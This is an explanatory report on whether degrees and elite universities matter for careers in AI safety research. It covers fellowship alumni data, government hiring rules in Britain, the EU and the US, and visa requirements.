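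Both sides wanted more experience at Redwood, so they were closer than the word "nonsense" suggests, but they disagreed about whether a PhD is the right sign of it. One of Omega's examples supports Nanda. Omega cited two papers to show that others had matched Redwood's best paper for far less money. A pair of PhD students wrote one, and two independent researchers did most of the other. Nanda was one of the independent researchers, and he said he had finished the core research before Steinhardt got involved as a mentor.

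### Who gets in

People with advanced degrees are common among those whom fellowships select, as we would expect if degrees matter as much as their defenders say. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, 46% of the total, responded. Of these respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD.

Those shares add up to 100%, but they could still omit one or two alumni without degrees. No whole number of people out of 72 comes to exactly 20%, so either MATS rounded its figures or some people skipped the question. Some alumni may also have joined MATS before finishing a degree. They took part between late 2021 and summer 2023, and an undergraduate from an early cohort could easily have graduated before the survey. The PhD figure probably understates how many alumni had PhD training, because it counts only completed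 degrees. Several of the alumni MATS quotes were partway through a PhD, and they presumably appear under bachelor's or master's. More than half of all alumni also didn't answer the survey.

Nanda's description of his own scholars is more recent and counts students as students. In August 2025 he listed the backgrounds of the 33 people in his four latest cohorts:

| Background | Scholars | Who they were |
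|---|---|---|
| PhD level or beyond | 12 | Nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, a physics PhD student and two postdocs |
| Master's students | 3 | All in machine learning |
| Undergraduates | 7 | Subjects not given |
| Described by occupation | 11 | Five former software engineers, three independent researchers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur |

Twelve of Nanda's 33 scholars had at least started a PhD, even though he says he wants the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials. The number could be higher, because he doesn't give the education of the 11 people he describes by occupation. Most of those 11 probably have degrees, since quantitative trading firms, for example, rarely hire people without one. But seven of the 33 were undergraduates, who had presumably not finished a first degree when he took them on, though they were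 likely to. The list is good evidence that people can get in before they graduate, but it provides little evidence about people who never went to university.

As with Anthropic's share of PhDs, neither set of figures shows whether selectors prefer people with degrees, because neither includes data on applicants. For example, 20% of MATS alumni have PhDs. If 20% of applicants also had PhDs, having one made no difference on average. If only 5% did, people with PhDs got in at more than four times the rate of everyone else. Even then, selectors might have ignored degrees and found that people with several years of research experience submitted better work. People without degrees may also assume they would be rejected and never apply.

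### Elite universities

Most of these arguments are about degrees, and the case for a famous university needs its own evidence. Gleave and colleagues come closest to making that case. They think where someone does a PhD matters enormously, because students learn from the people around them, and professors in top departments are comparable to senior team leads at the best company labs. They say an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

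For a PhD offer, however, they suggest asking how good the supervisor is as a researcher and mentor, how interested the supervisor is in AI safety, and how freely students can choose projects. The university's name isn't on their list, and its ranking doesn't always predict the answers. The two academic interpretability labs that Nanda recommends most warmly are at Harvard and at Northeastern, which is much less prestigious, and his longer list of groups he rates highly includes ones at Boston University, Maryland and Tel Aviv.

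An elite first degree is harder to justify as training, since most undergraduates spend their time on standard courses that many universities teach well. It might still work as a filter, because it shows that someone got through competitive admissions. It is hard to tell whether it has that effect in AI safety, because MATS's alumni survey and Nanda's list both give people's degrees but not their universities.

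The careers of the people in this argument hint that attending an elite university might matter. Nanda has no PhD, but 80,000 Hours, which advised him, records that he took his mathematics degree at Cambridge and spent his summers as an intern in quantitative finance. After graduating he did three more internships, at DeepMind, a Berkeley research centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the last of which 80,000 Hours helped him find. Anthropic then offered him a job. Gleave, who is on the other side of the argument about PhDs, also took his first degree at Cambridge. Two careers prove nothing about the field, and Nanda might have done as well from any university. But his career is better evidence that someone can skip the PhD than that someone can skip the famous university. Chris Olah, who has no degree, is a better example of the second.

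MATS may be able to use its own records to test whether a famous university's name helps applicants, because it reviews fellows' extension applications blind. If graduates of famous universities do much better at the first screen, where selectors see an applicant's background, than in the blind review, the name is probably helping them. The comparison would be rough, because only people who passed the first screen reach the blind review.

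## Where governments and visa rules ask for a degree

A company can drop a degree requirement whenever it likes, but a government body may not be able to, because a law or staffing rule can set the minimum education for a whole class of jobs. The public bodies that test or regulate advanced AI in Britain, the European Union and the United States have very different rules, so the same person could qualify for a job in London but not in Brussels.

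### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests and studies advanced AI for the British government. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert closed on 7 June 2026 and was for the Model Transparency team, which studies how to keep safety testing reliable when models notice they are being tested or hide their reasoning. AISI named no degree in the advert. It required a track record of relevant, high-quality work, and accepted technical publications, blog posts or other public contributions as evidence. For research scientists, it counted training through MATS or a similar programme as a useful signal but didn't require it. AISI expected to pay most of the people it hired £85,000 to £95,000, so these weren't trainee posts.

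Britain normally fills civil service jobs through fair and open competition, but Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments if the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to getting from application to onboarding in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it gave AISI "Class Approvals" to hire a small number of people for agreed types of role, provided they went through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, later raised the department's allowance of exceptions, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

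The exemption lets AISI hire faster, but it has nothing to do with degrees. Hiring outside open competition could favour people with elite credentials, because a team in a hurry may start with people it already knows of. The compulsory interviews and the monitoring reduce that risk, and AISI advertised the transparency jobs publicly.

For the most sensitive jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI), where applicants have lived matters more than where they studied. AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but everyone it hires needs a criminal record check and a basic background check, and it strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Its advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026, named no degree, but the job came with two higher levels of clearance. The first normally requires five years of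 living in the UK, and the second, Developed Vetting, typically requires about ten. A Harvard professor who had moved to London the year before would probably have failed on residence.

### The EU AI Office

In July 2026, the European Commission called for applicants to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). The Commission expected to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027 if its budget allowed. The contracts last a year at first and can run for up to six years.

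Every applicant must be an EU citizen, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also pass a standard test before the Commission can hire them, although they only need to register for it when they apply. The *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) from EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, describes a 65-minute test with 40 multiple-choice questions on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, none of them about AI. Candidates need half marks on the verbal part and on the other two parts combined. A pass is valid for ten years, and people who fail generally have to wait four months before trying again.

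The education requirement depends on the job. A legal officer needs one of two combinations:

- a master's degree in law and at least two years of relevant experience, or
- a bachelor's degree in law and at least three years of relevant experience.

The experience must be in EU digital, competition or product safety law and include hands-on compliance work. At least one member state must recognise any degree from outside the EU.

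For technology specialists, the Commission describes ten kinds of expertise, including one for AI safety that covers model evaluations, interpretability and alignment. It doesn't name a degree for any of them, but the posts are in Function Group IV, the top category of contract staff. For that group, Article 82 of the EU's Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (EUR-Lex version of 1 January 2026) requires completed university studies of at least three years, with a diploma. "Professional training of an equivalent level" is accepted instead only where the interest of the service justifies it.

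So training can replace the degree, but only at the Commission's discretion. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. For Function Groups II and III, the same article accepts "professional training or professional experience", so the drafters probably left experience out of the rule for Group IV on purpose. On that reading, a self-taught engineer with ten years at an AI company wouldn't qualify without some formal training. This is much stricter than the equivalent-experience clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

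Individual notices can be even stricter. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a notice for a single legal officer that closed on 17 August, listed the three-year diploma without offering training as an alternative. The Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), a notice for a team leader on technical requirements and regulated products, required a master's degree in law and called a PhD "highly desirable".

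Technologists, though, can now apply to the Commission with only a bachelor's degree. When it recruited technology specialists in early 2024, it required a master's degree in a relevant subject and at least a year's technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

### Job series in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models for the US government. It hires under direct-hire authority, which is for filling jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Human resources staff send the hiring manager everyone who meets the minimum qualifications, without ranking them or giving veterans the usual preference.

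The minimum depends on the job series, the occupational category in which the agency advertises the job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, sets a standard for each series. Four of them matter most for this kind of work:

| Job series | Example at CAISI | Minimum education | Can experience replace a degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2210, information technology | Member of technical staff; AI research scientist | None | No degree required |
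| 1550, computer science | AI standards architect; cyber expert | Bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's with enough mathematics, statistics and computing | No |
| 1560, data science | None found among recent adverts | Relevant degree, or 30 semester hours of relevant courses plus more education or experience | Partly |
| 0101, social science | Manager for partnerships with AI companies | Relevant degree, or a mix of education and experience, or four years' experience | Yes |

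CAISI's advert for a member of technical staff to evaluate AI systems asks for at least one year of specialised experience and states that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position." A doctorate alone therefore doesn't meet the minimum, though research done during one might count as experience, because CAISI accepts unpaid work. Its advert for a research scientist in the same series is more academic and wants authorship of high-quality, peer-reviewed papers. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the job title as "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)", and the "IT Specialist" part lets a published researcher without a degree apply.

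OPM's *Computer Science Series 1550*, by contrast, requires a bachelor's degree and doesn't accept experience in its place. The degree can be in another subject if it included 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science, about a year of full-time study. Half of those hours must be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. CAISI's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), posted on 3 February, applied this standard to a job writing technical guidelines. For a job on the hacking abilities of AI models, CAISI also required university transcripts and a current top-secret clearance. A self-taught hacker would be ineligible for that job even if they were better at it than any graduate who applied.

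The other two series let experience replace some or all of a degree. CAISI accepts four years of experience instead of a degree for a manager of its partnerships with AI companies, if that experience gave the applicant knowledge equivalent to a degree in a social science. OPM's *Qualifications Standard for Data Science Series, 1560* lets experience replace part of a degree but still requires the 30 semester hours of courses.

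### What the Chance to Compete Act changed

The U.S. Congress described its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* as replacing "degree-based hiring with skills- and competency-based hiring". The act became law on 23 December 2024, but it didn't abolish any degree requirement. It mainly changes how agencies test applicants. Agencies had often relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills. For the first three years, agencies must prefer technical assessments, such as a work-related exercise or a structured interview designed with an expert in the job. From 23 December 2027 they must use them, unless the head of an agency certifies that this is impracticable for a particular job series.

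On degrees, Congress told OPM only to review whether evidence justified the existing requirements and to recommend changes within a year. OPM has since gone further on its own authority. In a memo of 24 April 2026, *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series*, OPM set out to rewrite the job series and reduce "unnecessary reliance on educational credentials". An OPM official told the news site Nextgov/FCW, in an article reposted by beSpacific, that the new standards for technology staff no longer include degree requirements and that OPM is rewriting the standards for all 604 series. The February rule may have changed, so applicants for a computer science job should check the "Basic Requirements" in the current advert.

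Peter Bonner, a former OPM hiring manager, told Bloomberg Government in *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs* that he would "have a problem" with removing the degree requirement for civil engineers. The same article warns that agencies could hire unqualified people if they drop degree requirements before they have tests to replace them. AI evaluators are easier to test than civil engineers, because a candidate can run an evaluation in a work test but can't build a bridge in one. Someone still has to write and mark the test, though, and lack of money has held back earlier attempts at this kind of hiring.

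### Policy fellowships and think tanks

Some people work with government without becoming government employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. OPM's series standards are for federal appointments, so they don't automatically apply to a guest researcher paid from elsewhere.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service similarly funds fellows with expertise in emerging technology to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Members of Congress hire staff on their own terms, so a fellow in a congressional office doesn't have to fit a job series. But the host still has to agree to take the fellow, and many people competing for policy jobs in Washington have a master's or law degree.

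Think tanks vary as well. RAND, a large American research organisation that works on AI policy, has traditionally tied its research grades to degrees, with assistants usually holding a bachelor's, analysts a master's and full researchers a doctorate. Someone without a degree probably has a better chance at GovAI, where applicants for the summer research fellowship can show their ability in a paid work test.

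### When the visa needs the degree

An employer willing to hire someone without a degree may be unable to get them a visa. The H-1B is the main US visa for graduate-level jobs, and both the job and the person have to qualify. Under Title 8, section 214.2(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations, as amended on 17 January 2025, the job must normally need at least a bachelor's degree in a directly related subject, or the equivalent. Advertising a job as open to people with any education therefore gives immigration officials a reason to refuse, although the employer can still argue that the duties are so specialised that people who do them usually have a degree.

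A person without a degree can qualify through experience, at a rate of three years of specialised work or training for each missing year of university. A bachelor's degree in the US normally takes four years, which gives:

- no university study: 4 × 3 = 12 years of experience
- two years completed: 2 × 3 = 6 years
- three years completed: 1 × 3 = 3 years

Someone who went straight from school into machine learning at 18 would therefore be 30 before they qualified this way, though Anthropic might accept them after four or five years of work.

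Experience counts only if the applicant used the specialised knowledge that the occupation requires and worked with colleagues who had a degree in the field or its equivalent. The applicant also needs some recognition of their expertise, such as statements from two recognised authorities or published material by or about them. These rules suit independent researchers poorly. Three years of excellent interpretability research done alone at home might impress Nanda, but it would be hard to present as work among qualified colleagues. A history graduate who moved into machine learning may also have to rely on experience, because the degree has to be in a related subject.

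A higher degree also improves the odds of getting an H-1B. Congress limits the total number of new H-1Bs for most companies to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's or doctorate from an American university. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit.

The O-1A visa, for people with extraordinary ability in fields including science and business, has no degree requirement. Under 8 CFR 214.2(o), as it stood in 2025, applicants need a major international prize or at least three of eight kinds of evidence. These include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, judging other people's work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and a high salary. Officials then decide whether the person is among the small percentage at the very top of the field. A researcher with several influential papers, some peer reviewing and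 a senior job at a known lab has a plausible case, but someone with one workshop paper almost certainly doesn't, even if the paper led to a job offer.

Britain's Global Talent visa is also based on achievement, but it accepts people who show exceptional promise as well as established leaders, and most applicants don't need a job offer. In 2025, its digital technology route didn't require a degree. Researchers who applied through peer review needed a PhD or equivalent research experience, which could come from industry.

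Many people won't need to meet that standard, because Britain's ordinary Skilled Worker visa is easier for people without degrees than the H-1B. Since 22 July 2025 most newly sponsored jobs have had to be at graduate level, but the worker doesn't have to be a graduate. So AISI or a London company could sponsor a self-taught engineer, as long as the job and salary qualify.

Another British visa, the High Potential Individual visa, depends on which university someone attended. It is for people who graduated within the past five years from a university on a government list of highly ranked institutions outside the UK, such as Stanford. The government lengthened the list in November 2025. Applicants don't need a job offer or any experience in AI, but a self-taught researcher without a qualifying degree can't apply, even with five good papers.
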